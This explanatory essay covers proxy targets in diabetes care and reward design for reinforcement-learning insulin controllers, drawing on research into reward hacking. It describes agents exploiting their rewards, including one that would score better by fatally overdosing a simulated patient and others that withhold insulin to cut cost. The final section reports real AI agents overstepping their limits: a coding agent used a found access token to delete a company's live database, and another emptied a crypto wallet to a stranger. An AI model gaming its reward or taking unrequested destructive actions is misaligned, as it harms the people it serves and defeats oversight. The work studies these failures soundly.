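These failures have different causes, so a repair for one may not help another. In intensive care, glucose stopped tracking survival when doctors pushed it close to normal. The evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to different glucose targets and counted deaths, and the repair was to set a higher target. ACCORD is less clear, because the patients who actually reached a low HbA1c did well. The danger there may have come from how hard doctors pushed to lower it, in which case limiting the number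 of drugs would have helped more than raising the target.

The 7% measure had a different fault when plans applied it to people in their seventies. HbA1c still predicts retinopathy at that age, but many patients will die of something else before they benefit from tighter control. Disagreement over this resurfaced in the 2018 guideline dispute. Excluding those patients, or giving them a looser target as Britain did, fixes this problem.

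HEDIS did not count episodes of low glucose, so a doctor got full credit for a 40-year-old on insulin who had an HbA1c of 6.8% and three seizures from low glucose. Fixing this takes a second measure, and NCQA has since added one that counts emergency visits for low glucose among older people with diabetes. Counting lows would have prevented few of the extra deaths in ACCORD, however, if Bonds and colleagues are right that severe lows explain few of them.

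### Hospital measures that count both harms

The US agency that runs Medicare has introduced two measures for hospital patients. One counts hospital stays in which a patient's glucose falls below 40 mg/dL within 24 hours of receiving a glucose-lowering drug, unless a repeat test within five minutes reads above 80. The other counts days when a patient's glucose goes above 300. Hospitals could start reporting both in 2023, and in 2024 the agency scheduled mandatory reporting to begin in 2026.

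The two cut-offs are nearly equal on Kovatchev's scale, where 40 scores the same as about 310, though this may be a coincidence. The agency does not add the two results together, so it does not need to decide how many days on one measure equal a stay on the other. A hospital that prevents highs by giving too much insulin will do better on the measure of highs and worse on the measure of lows.

A hospital could also try to improve its results by testing less often. The measure of high blood sugar guards against this by counting a day without a test as a failure if the patient had readings of 200 or more on each of the two days before. The measure of low blood sugar has no such rule, so a low that nobody tests for does not count against the hospital.

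## Using a risk index as the reward for an insulin controller

Doctors who treat to a target also rely on their training and habits. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score, and it has nothing else to guide it. If the reward function that sets the score omits something or weighs it wrongly, the error will affect the agent's doses. Researchers often test such agents on glucose control because good simulators let them learn on virtual patients, where a fatal dosing error harms no one.

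### One dose every five minutes

Fox and colleagues used a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Their version simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each eats up to three meals and three snacks a day, at random times and in random amounts.

Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the past four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. A neural network turns these into a dose, from zero to roughly what the patient would take for a normal meal. The simulator calculates the new glucose level and adds the noise of a real sensor, and the reward function scores the result. In the basic version, the agent gets no information about meals and has to infer them from the readings. Half of the network's output range corresponds to no insulin, which makes caution easy to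 learn. When the researchers removed that half for one virtual child, catastrophic failures (glucose below 5 mg/dL) rose from 0 to 6.6% of runs.

The agent learns to maximise a discounted total of its rewards:

total = r₁ + 0.99 × r₂ + 0.99² × r₃ + …

The reward has to come from something the simulator calculates at every step, and the simulator doesn't model seizures or kidney failure. Clinical risk indices are suitable because they already convert a single glucose reading into a danger score. Fox and colleagues set the reward to minus the Magni risk, so safer readings earn higher rewards. They also tried time in range and distance from a target, but the Magni risk led to less hypoglycemia. One likely reason is that time in range scores 69 and 30 mg/dL the same, so an agent can't learn from it that 30 is far worse.

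The researchers tested each controller on 90,000 simulated days, in ten-day runs. The table gives the median run. The conventional controller sets insulin based on how far glucose is above a target, how long it has been there and how fast it is changing.

| Controller | Magni risk | Below 70 | Above 180 | In range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With notice of meals** | | | | |
| Standard dosing rule | 8.34 | 2.6% | 23.9% | 71.1% |
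| Conventional controller | 8.31 | 3.2% | 18.7% | 76.5% |
| Learned controller | 4.24 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 77.1% |
| **Without notice of meals** | | | | |
| Conventional controller | 8.86 | 2.0% | 24.7% | 71.7% |
| Learned controller | 6.50 | 0.7% | 26.2% | 72.7% |

The paper's main result is that median risk fell from 8.34 under the standard dosing rule to 4.24 under the learned controller with notice of meals. According to the abstract, total time below 70 also fell, from 4,610 days to 6. The 6-day figure doesn't fit the results table, in which a quarter of the learned controller's runs spent at least 0.9% of the time below 70. Those runs alone add up to about 200 days below 70.

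The gains came almost entirely from fewer lows. When meals were announced, the learned controller had about half the risk score of the conventional one, but its time in range was nearly the same and it left glucose high for longer. The Magni risk penalizes lows heavily, so training reduced lows while allowing more highs. A reward that weighted lows and highs differently would probably have produced a different controller.

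### When dying early scores best

The Magni risk is never negative, so a reward of minus the risk is never positive, and on most steps it is negative. A training run ends when glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 1,000, and the penalties then stop. An agent can therefore improve its total reward by killing the patient quickly.

The size of this incentive depends on how well the agent is doing. A patient who stays at 180 mg/dL scores about −3.5 per step, or −10,000 over ten days. An overdose that takes the same patient steadily from 180 to 10 mg/dL in two hours scores about −1,300 in total, with no further penalty afterward. Without discounting, the overdose therefore earns a much higher total reward.

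With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that holds glucose steady at 180 loses only about 350 points however long the patient lives. An agent that gives the overdose loses roughly 1,050, so it does better to keep the patient alive. But an agent that leaves glucose at 350 loses about 4,300 points, so it does better to end the run with an overdose. The incentive to overdose is therefore most dangerous early in training, when the agent still controls glucose badly.

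Fox and colleagues closed this loophole with a penalty of −100,000 for any run that reached the fatal limits. In a test on six patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of runs. After discounting, the penalty is still about 5,500 points for a death one day ahead and about 300 for a death two days ahead.

They used a different fix when they adapted a trained controller to a new patient. They dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, so a step's reward is negative only when the risk exceeds 100, at a glucose below about 36 mg/dL or above about 570. The added 100 affects which policy is best only because death ends the run and cuts off later rewards. If runs never ended, every policy would gain the same amount. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 100 per step forever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.99), or 10,000, so the change is equivalent to a penalty of 10,000 for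 death, a tenth of the original penalty.

The adapted controllers failed in 0.22% of runs, compared with 0.07% for controllers trained from scratch on each patient. The failure rate was zero before any training on the new patient and 0.5% after five rounds. Fox and colleagues suggest that training on the individual may have made the dosing too aggressive. The smaller penalty for death may also have contributed, but they did not test this. These rates probably overstate the real danger, because the virtual patients never eat in response to low blood sugar.

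How the researchers chose the final controller mattered even more than the penalty. An agent's performance varies during training, so they saved a version after each round and compared several ways of choosing one. Choosing the last version led to catastrophic failure in almost half of the test runs, and choosing the one with the lowest average risk in a trial run still led to failure in nearly a fifth. Failures dropped to 0.07% when they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL, then chose the one with the lowest risk. The 2019 clinical targets also put a limit on lows first and a score second.

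Rare failures were also easy to miss. The adapted controllers failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but none of those failures occurred in the first five sets of random conditions, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time.

### Eight hours of foresight

The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent's total reward effectively reaches. With a factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, the weights add up to 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. A harm one day ahead keeps 5.5% of its weight, and a harm one week ahead keeps about one part in 600 million. Health economists who discount at 3.5% a year still give 42% of full weight to a harm 25 years away. An agent that acts every five minutes would need a discount factor of about 0.9999997 to match them.

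Eight hours is long enough for the agent to learn most of what a dose does to glucose, including a low three hours later, but far too short for it to learn about damage to the eyes and kidneys. Slow damage enters the training only through the immediate penalty for each high reading. An hour at 250 mg/dL adds about 210 points of penalty, which must account for everything that hour might contribute to blindness or kidney failure decades later. Nobody fitted the Magni constants to such outcomes. If the penalty is too small, the agent will run glucose too high, and no later reward will correct it.

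A longer horizon would not solve this by itself, because the simulator does not model damage to the retina, or harm that develops over weeks, such as when repeated lows dull a person's warning symptoms. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a four-hour window of inputs discourages the agent from learning long-term patterns. They also note that their reward does not penalize insulin use, so the agent might use more than necessary.

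### Formulas that don't survive copying

The reward formula that Fox and colleagues print has a misplaced bracket as well as the wrong outer constant. Magni's function subtracts 3.7932 before multiplying by the constant, but the printed version subtracts it afterwards:

r(g) = 10 × [3.35506 × (ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932]²

The constant alone would do no harm, but with the bracket in the wrong place the formula gives a risk of 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280 mg/dL, where both should be 25. It gives a risk of zero, which should mark the safest glucose level, at about 3 mg/dL.

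*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2025) uses the Magni risk to choose diet and exercise prescriptions from US health survey data. The paper places the bracket correctly but repeats the constant 3.35506, which suggests that the formula came from a later paper and not from Magni's own. It also lists the glucose unit as mmol/L, although the constants only work in mg/dL. With glucose in mmol/L, the formula reaches zero risk at about 139 mmol/L (2,500 mg/dL), so higher glucose scores better across the whole survivable range.

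| Glucose, mg/dL (mmol/L) | Risk with Magni's constants | As printed in 2020 | As printed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (3) | 48 | 471 | 828 |
| 126 (7) | 0.5 | 761 | 473 |
| 180 (10) | 3.5 | 901 | 359 |
| 360 (20) | 46 | 1,200 | 188 |

An agent that followed the 2020 text exactly would push glucose down without limit, and one that followed the 2025 text would push it up.

These errors are in the printed papers, and the programs may have computed something different. The 2020 controllers plainly avoided lows, which they would not have learned from the printed formula, and their code was released. The 2025 case is harder to judge. Tang lists the survey variables in mmol/L, but the program may have converted them first. The paper's results are training losses and reward curves, which would level off just as smoothly with the wrong units. A reader can catch such an error by putting two or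 three familiar glucose values into the formula.

### Newer rewards, different exchange rates

Later designs also weight lows more heavily than highs, but they differ in how much. Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) write in *GUIDE* that reward design in this field lacks standardisation. Their agent gives people on automated pumps hourly advice about extra insulin and snacks. The penalty is 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and 2 points for each mg/dL above 180, while a reading in range scores up to 100 points, with the maximum at 125 mg/dL.

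In *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs*, Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok (2026) penalize each hour with glucose below 70 by 3 points, each hour above 250 by 2, and each hour between 180 and 250 by 1. They trained their method on simulated data and on records from 25 elderly people with type 1 diabetes.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) trains an agent to run an insulin pump, then trains a language model to copy the agent's doses and explain them. The agent's reward is 10 × (100 − Kovatchev's risk), which is positive at nearly every survivable glucose level, so the agent gains nothing by ending a run early. If glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or lower, the reward is −15,000. The drop is abrupt, since a reading of 40 still earns about 640 of a possible 1,000 points. Separate fixed rules can override the language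 model, for example by blocking mealtime and correction doses when glucose is near the low range and falling fast.

The same question arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) forecast glucose for people who inject insulin and search for the dose with the lowest cost. The cost is the squared distance from a target glucose level, with up to five times more weight on readings below it. They also limit how much each dose can differ from the previous one. As printed, the limit requires a difference of exactly three units, but the intended rule is presumably at most three.

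The table shows how many minutes at a high glucose level count the same as one minute at 50 mg/dL under each design. Each loss is the drop from the best available score, excluding special penalties for fatal lows. The squared-error figures assume a target of 140 mg/dL and a perfect forecast.

| Design | Minutes at 215 | Minutes at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of 7 and 2 per mg/dL | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Kovatchev's risk | 1.5 | 0.7 |
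| Hourly charges of 3, 2 and 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Magni risk, as in 2020 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Squared error, up to five times heavier below target | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The designs differ fivefold in how heavily they penalize moderate highs, which are by far the most common problem. The reward with slopes of 7 for lows and 2 for highs penalizes an hour at 300 mg/dL more than an hour at 50, despite its steeper slope for lows. This is because glucose can fall only 70 mg/dL below the lower line but can rise hundreds above the upper one.

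The hourly penalties have the opposite weakness, because the penalty is the same for a glucose of 69 as for one of 35. A plan also gains a point a day if it adds an hour below 70 and removes four hours between 180 and 250. Few geriatricians would accept that trade, because the extra hour alone is four times the limit for older patients in the 2019 targets.

The designs also use different time horizons. Khamesian and colleagues train on 24-hour episodes. Lee and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 once a day, at night, which gives an effective horizon of about ten days. Tang counts only the immediate result. Even ten days is too short to capture slow harm directly, so only the penalty for high readings represents it.

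### Limits inside the learning algorithm

A designer can avoid choosing a fixed exchange rate by giving the agent two scores, a reward and a cost. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy that does this:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The limit d works like the 4% cap on time below 70. A common method trains the agent to maximise reward − λ × cost and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the cost is over the limit, which makes the agent more cautious, and falls when the cost is under it. The designer chooses the limit, and training finds the exchange rate λ needed to meet it. A patient whose glucose swings widely will usually need a higher λ than one whose glucose is steady.

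The limit is on an expected value, which is an average, so many uneventful runs can offset one disastrous run unless the designer sets a very large penalty for a disaster. The limit also holds only for the patients used in training.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether safety learned on one patient carries over to others. Lamp works for Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and the virtual patient may decline. The researchers trained eight constrained algorithms, each on a single virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes, and tested them on nine others.

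On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the researchers' safety requirements on average, with more than 80% time in range and a Kovatchev risk below 5. Their average time in range was between 83% and 89%. On new patients, all seven missed both requirements. Their average time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%, and their average risk rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm averaged less than 40% time in range in both groups.

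The test is severe, since few developers would train a medical device on one person. The new patients' time in range would still meet the 70% clinical target for most adults. Even so, the test shows that an agent can satisfy its limit throughout training and break it with the next patient. The main comparison doesn't list time below 70 mg/dL separately, so it's unclear how much of the deterioration came from low glucose.

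Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield" that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A second model, which adapts to the patient's recent readings, forecasts glucose for about two hours under each candidate dose. The shield gives a lower score to doses likely to take glucose below 80, which is 10 above the hypoglycemia line. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by an average of 4.5 points across the eight algorithms, or about 6 points excluding the two that gained nothing.

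A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. It corrected highs so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which caused the next high. The forecasting shield overreacted to small errors near the threshold, so the researchers switched it off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the point where hypoglycemia begins, and relied on the underlying agent there. Outside that range, the shield makes a risky dose less likely but still possible. The researchers also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate its forecasts.

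Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object to constrained learning in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on reward hacking that uses glucose control as a test case. They argue that it "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The diabetes testbed supports their view. Its cost function combines glucose risk with penalties for intervening too often, because frequent corrections burden patients. A single limit therefore applies to both, and the designers had to decide how to weigh glucose risk against the burden of treatment.

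The shift can still be worth making if the limit is in units that people understand. A patient or doctor can argue about "no more than an hour a day below 70" and check whether the controller kept to it, which hardly anyone could do with slopes of 7 and 2.

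## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Most of the insulin controllers described so far learned from one formula, and their designers judged them largely by the same formula. To study reward hacking, researchers need two formulas. The agent learns from the first, called the proxy reward, while the second is hidden from the agent and represents the designer's goal. Reward hacking appears as a rising proxy score and a falling goal score. The glucose simulator suits these experiments because health and money are natural bases for the two formulas, and the patients are virtual.

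### A safer treatment that costs more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. As they made the agents stronger, mainly by enlarging their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times, the goal score fell with five of the nine proxies, and suddenly in four of those cases. In one traffic test, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, which kept the average speed high because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

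Four of the nine proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered the goal score. The other five measured something different from the goal, or only part of it, and four of these lowered the goal score. This suggests that leaving out a harm is more dangerous than weighting it badly. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers picked the nine cases by hand. The badly weighted Atari reward also lowered the goal score when the agent trained for long enough.

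In the glucose case, the proxy was a clinical risk score and the goal was the expected cost to a patient who pays for treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk score further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or three months' supply for someone who uses 45 units a day. A controller that gives five extra units a day adds $584 a year, so it has to prevent one visit about every 28 months to pay for itself. The risk score doesn't include prices. Many doctors would call the larger network's treatment better even after considering the cost, but a patient who struggles to pay for insulin might reasonably disagree.

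### What each formula charges for

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print both formulas, which they attribute to Pan and colleagues. For each five-minute step, with glucose g and an insulin dose of u units, they are:

health reward = −10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² − 10u

cost reward = −0.32u, minus a further 0.128 if g is below 70

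Both also give a very large penalty if the patient dies. The health reward is Magni's risk, here with the correct constants and brackets, plus a charge for insulin. The 0.128 is the cost of ten emergency visits at $1,350 each, divided by the 105,120 five-minute steps in a year. This amounts to assuming that a person who spent a whole year below 70 mg/dL would need ten emergency visits.

Both formulas penalise insulin, so we can express their glucose penalties as amounts of insulin. The table shows how much insulin gives the agent the same penalty as five minutes at each glucose level.

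| Glucose, mg/dL | Health formula | Cost formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.4 units | 0.4 units |
| 54 | 4.8 units | 0.4 units |
| 180 | 0.3 units | 0 |
| 300 | 3.0 units | 0 |
| 500 | 8.2 units | 0 |

The cost formula treats glucose readings of 69 and 40 mg/dL as equally bad, and it assigns no cost to high glucose until it causes death. It also puts a low price on hypoglycemia. In simulated tests by Fox and colleagues, a conventional controller without notice of meals spent 2.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The formula prices that at $270 a year, so a controller that prevented all of those lows would still cost more overall if it used more than 2.3 extra units of insulin a day.

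The formula is incomplete even as a measure of cost, because it omits eye surgery, dialysis and hospital care for ketoacidosis, all of which are expensive. An insurer that trained a controller on it could end up with larger bills.

### Making cost the proxy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed, so health risk is the goal and cost is the proxy. The paper also gives a formal definition of reward hacking, which is hard to define. "Optimising the reward makes the goal worse" would also cover a reward that is the goal with a minus sign, which nobody would choose as a proxy. Under a stricter definition, in which a proxy is safe only if it is the goal on a different scale, nearly every reward in use would count as unsafe.

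Their definition starts from a baseline policy, which is some existing way of acting. For insulin, the baseline is a network trained to imitate a conventional controller. The definition has two parts:

- A reward is a proxy for the goal if the two have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the baseline produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy scores lower on the goal than the baseline does.

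Cost meets the first condition, probably because a conventional controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the steps that cost more also tend to be riskier. That correlation depends on how the controller behaves, and it disappears once an agent learns to withhold insulin, because steps with high glucose then cost little. HbA1c failed in a similar way. It predicted deaths under ordinary care, but in the ACCORD trial more people died when doctors pushed it towards normal.

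The verdict depends on the baseline, since almost any controller would look acceptable next to one that gives no insulin. This definition would require evidence that the larger networks cost more than a conventional controller. Pan and colleagues compared them with smaller networks, so their glucose result doesn't establish this.

The table gives the health score, in thousands, for each training method. Scores closer to zero are better, and each trained result is the median of five runs.

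| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, kept close to the baseline's doses at each step | −74.8 |
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, kept close to the baseline's glucose levels and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health score itself | −43.4 |

The agent trained on cost alone scored more than eight times worse than the baseline. If these totals cover the 20-day runs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list for this simulator, the agent's average risk was 104 per step, which is the risk score for a steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL. A real person with type 1 diabetes would probably be in hospital with ketoacidosis long before day 20.

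One simulated case is enough to show that optimisation can ruin a proxy that tracks the goal well in ordinary use. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose proxies they expected to fail. The virtual patients also cannot protest, call a doctor or inject insulin themselves. In real life, someone would notice a glucose of 590 within a day or two, but a controller that used less insulin by letting average glucose drift from 154 to 190 might go unchallenged for years.

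### Whose goal it is

Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure when a controller lowered health risk but spent more money, while Laidlaw and colleagues counted the opposite result, lower spending and higher health risk, as the failure. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes cost as the proxy and health as the goal. The medical facts are the same in all three papers, but the goal depends on whose interests the researchers have in mind.

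Dangerously high glucose is a much more serious failure than a larger bill, so health is the more natural goal if a designer has to pick one. But most patients care about both health and cost, and would need a rate for trading one against the other. The health formula already implies such a rate through its charge for insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit, an hour at 54 mg/dL counts as about $18 of harm in the health formula and $1.54 in the cost formula.

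The health formula that Laidlaw and colleagues call the "true reward" is true only in the sense that they used it to score controllers. A controller that scores −43.4 is good at lowering Magni's risk, which is a proxy for the patient's health. No clinic has a formula for the patient's actual health to check its controller against.

### Why small changes in dose add up

The usual way to stop an agent from exploiting its reward is to penalise it for departing from a baseline policy. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. At each step, they compare the probabilities that the new policy and the baseline give to each possible action, and subtract a penalty for the difference.

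This did not work for insulin. An agent trained on cost learned to give slightly less insulin at each step. In a made-up example, the baseline gives 0.16 units every five minutes and the agent gives 0.14. Ordinary variation in dosing could easily hide that difference, but over 288 steps the shortfall comes to 5.8 units a day. For a person whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, the missing insulin would have lowered glucose by about 230 mg/dL in total. The agent soon faces glucose levels that the baseline almost never saw, even though each dose still looks normal.

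Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for reaching combinations of situation and action more or less often than the baseline does. They measure this difference with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which sums (p − q)² / q over all combinations, where p is the agent's share of time in a combination and q is the baseline's. Counting only whether glucose is above 300 mg/dL, the divergence is about 0.8 if the baseline spends 1% of the time above that level and the agent spends 10%. If the agent spends 50% of the time there, the divergence is about 24.

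They also prove a lower bound on how much the goal improves:

goal gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured from the baseline, in standard deviations of its step-by-step rewards. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy score rises by 1. If the divergence is 1, the goal score must rise by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the goal score could fall by as much as 0.25. A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty on divergence.

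The bound applies only while the agent stays within situations and actions that the baseline sometimes produces. It also doesn't guarantee improvement, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In the glucose test, the new penalty recovered about 86% of the gap between the baseline and the agent trained on health. But the researchers chose the penalty's strength by checking the health score, and a designer who could do that would have less need for a proxy.

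They ran the same comparison on a language model, with a small preference model as the proxy and a larger one as the goal. Training without a penalty lowered the goal score from 16.37 to 9.16, while the usual penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared version raised it to 16.94. Each reply in this test counts as a single action, so keeping close in actions is the same as keeping close in situations. The two differ when a model takes many steps in a row, as an insulin controller does.

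Comparing single actions may also be a weak way to catch reward hacking after training. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies in traffic and COVID tasks by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Their detectors rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did not run this test on the glucose task.

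### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different goals could have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the agent against an imaginary opponent, who may choose any goal with correlation r to the proxy under the baseline's behaviour and always picks the one on which the agent does worst. The opponent's choice has an exact solution, so the agent only has to maximise:

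r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the proxy gain over the baseline in standard deviations. This bound resembles the earlier one, but subtracting G² removes the part of the agent's drift that the proxy gain already accounts for. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

On the glucose task, the new method scored −48.2 thousand on health, compared with −49.7 thousand for the earlier remedy and −79.7 thousand for the baseline in this set of runs. The earlier remedy reached −48.3 thousand when Liu and colleagues trained its divergence estimate more thoroughly, so the new objective barely improved the score on the actual goal. It did much better in the worst case, where an opponent chooses the goal. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, it scored −1.71 there, compared with −255.07 for the earlier remedy.

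That comparison favours the new method, because the method optimises the worst case. The scale also sets the baseline at zero, so with a score of −1.71, the agent has no theoretical guarantee of beating the baseline, although it did so on Magni's risk.

The results depended heavily on the correlation that the researchers assumed:

| Assumed correlation | Health score, thousands |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −48.2 |
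| 0.8 | −33.3 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 |
| 0.1 | −169.3 |

At 0.6 and below, the agent did worse than the baseline on health. It also scored far below zero in the worst case, although it could have scored zero by copying the baseline, so the training must have missed a simple and safe solution. Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 because it gave the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the goal, but 0.8 was much better for health. At 0.8 the agent scored −33.3 on health, better than the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training directly on health. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable, but −43.4 is probably not the best possible score, so the 86% recovery is probably too high.

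Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation by scoring the goal on a sample of the baseline's steps. If doctors rated 100 independent steps and the sample correlation was 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86, which is precise enough to rule out the settings that failed here. Doctors would still have to say how bad each step is, and their answers would depend on how they are asked, as the differences between GRADE and the GRI suggest.

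A second version of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known measures, which makes the opponent's choice easier to inspect. Liu and colleagues did not test this version on glucose control because choosing suitable health measures takes medical knowledge.

### Rewards from plain-language descriptions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to spare people from writing reward formulas. One language model plays the person with a stake in the outcome, another plays a facilitator, and together they agree on a few measurable features of a treatment. The method then generates pairs of imaginary treatments, described only by their totals on these features. A language model picks the better treatment in each pair according to a written description of the person's goals, and a program fits weights to the choices. This is close to the discrete choice experiments that health economists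 run with patients, except that a language model answers the questions. The method never runs the simulator while building the reward.

They tested it with the health formula as the goal and then with the cost formula. For each, another language model wrote an everyday description, like one a careful person might write, and a detailed one. The detailed cost description gives the exchange rate. Avoiding one five-minute step of hypoglycemia is worth about 0.4 units of insulin, so avoiding an hour below 70 mg/dL is worth less than five units.

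The table shows how closely each resulting reward's ranking of 500 simulated treatments matched the goal formula's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Health as goal | Cost as goal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the reward, everyday description | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Language model writes the reward, detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Weights fitted to choices, everyday description | 0.85 | 0.89 |
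| Weights fitted to choices, detailed description | 0.84 | 0.95 |

When asked to write the reward directly, the language model did fairly well on cost but badly on health, even with the detailed description. The cost formula is a short list of prices, while the health formula depends on a curve that is hard to reconstruct from words. Fitting weights to choices worked for both. These results are averages of three runs, and some varied widely between runs, but the gap between the two methods on health is large. Writing the reward directly did better than fitting weights on one of the traffic goals.

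Plain language also makes a questionable goal easier to spot. The everyday description of the cost formula sums up the strategy as "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive". A doctor or patient would object to that immediately, but could easily miss the same goal in a formula with 0.32 and 0.128 in it.

No patients or doctors took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether people can judge imaginary treatments sensibly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a controller on any of the new rewards, because training is expensive. They argue that ranking many treatments is a broader test than checking one trained policy. The 500 treatments came from an agent at different stages of training, so they include good and bad ones. But cost also agreed with health on the baseline's behaviour, and that agreement ended when an agent optimised cost and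 reached glucose levels that the baseline almost never produced. The direct test would be to train a controller on each new reward and score it with the formula that the description came from.

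## Rewards for AI agents that can do irreversible damage

The insulin controllers that exploited their rewards worked on virtual patients, so they hurt nobody. Other AI agents already handle people's property. These are language models that can run commands, move files or send money, and some of their mistakes take effect faster than an insulin overdose.

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses. In the founder's account, reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command removed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the blog of Railway, which hosted the data, that nobody had told the agent to delete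 a database. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token (a password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Within days, Railway recovered the data an AI agent had deleted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and it now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

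In February, another agent made a mistake that nobody could undo. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account. Strangers then created a token in its name and put 5% of the supply in the wallet. The agent's software crashed and lost the conversation that mentioned these tokens. According to Pash's account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* by pashpashpash, the agent then bought about $300 worth of the token for a stranger who had asked for money, checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, and sent everything in the wallet. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000. Both figures for the loss use the market price, and selling 5% of all the tokens at once would probably have raised less.

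### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose an action gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, and doing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of success, the action is worth, on average:

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when:

p > L / (L + G)

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 1,500 times | 99.93% |

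The last row is roughly the wallet case, with a $300 gift against a $450,000 loss. An agent that acts at exactly its threshold breaks even on average. If that threshold is 99%, it will fail about ten times in 1,000 actions. That is tolerable if the failures are separate and the company can recover from each one. But a company that loses its only database may close before it gets the 99 successes that would have offset the loss. A designer can allow for this by raising L, but L then reflects a judgement about ruin rather than a sum of money.

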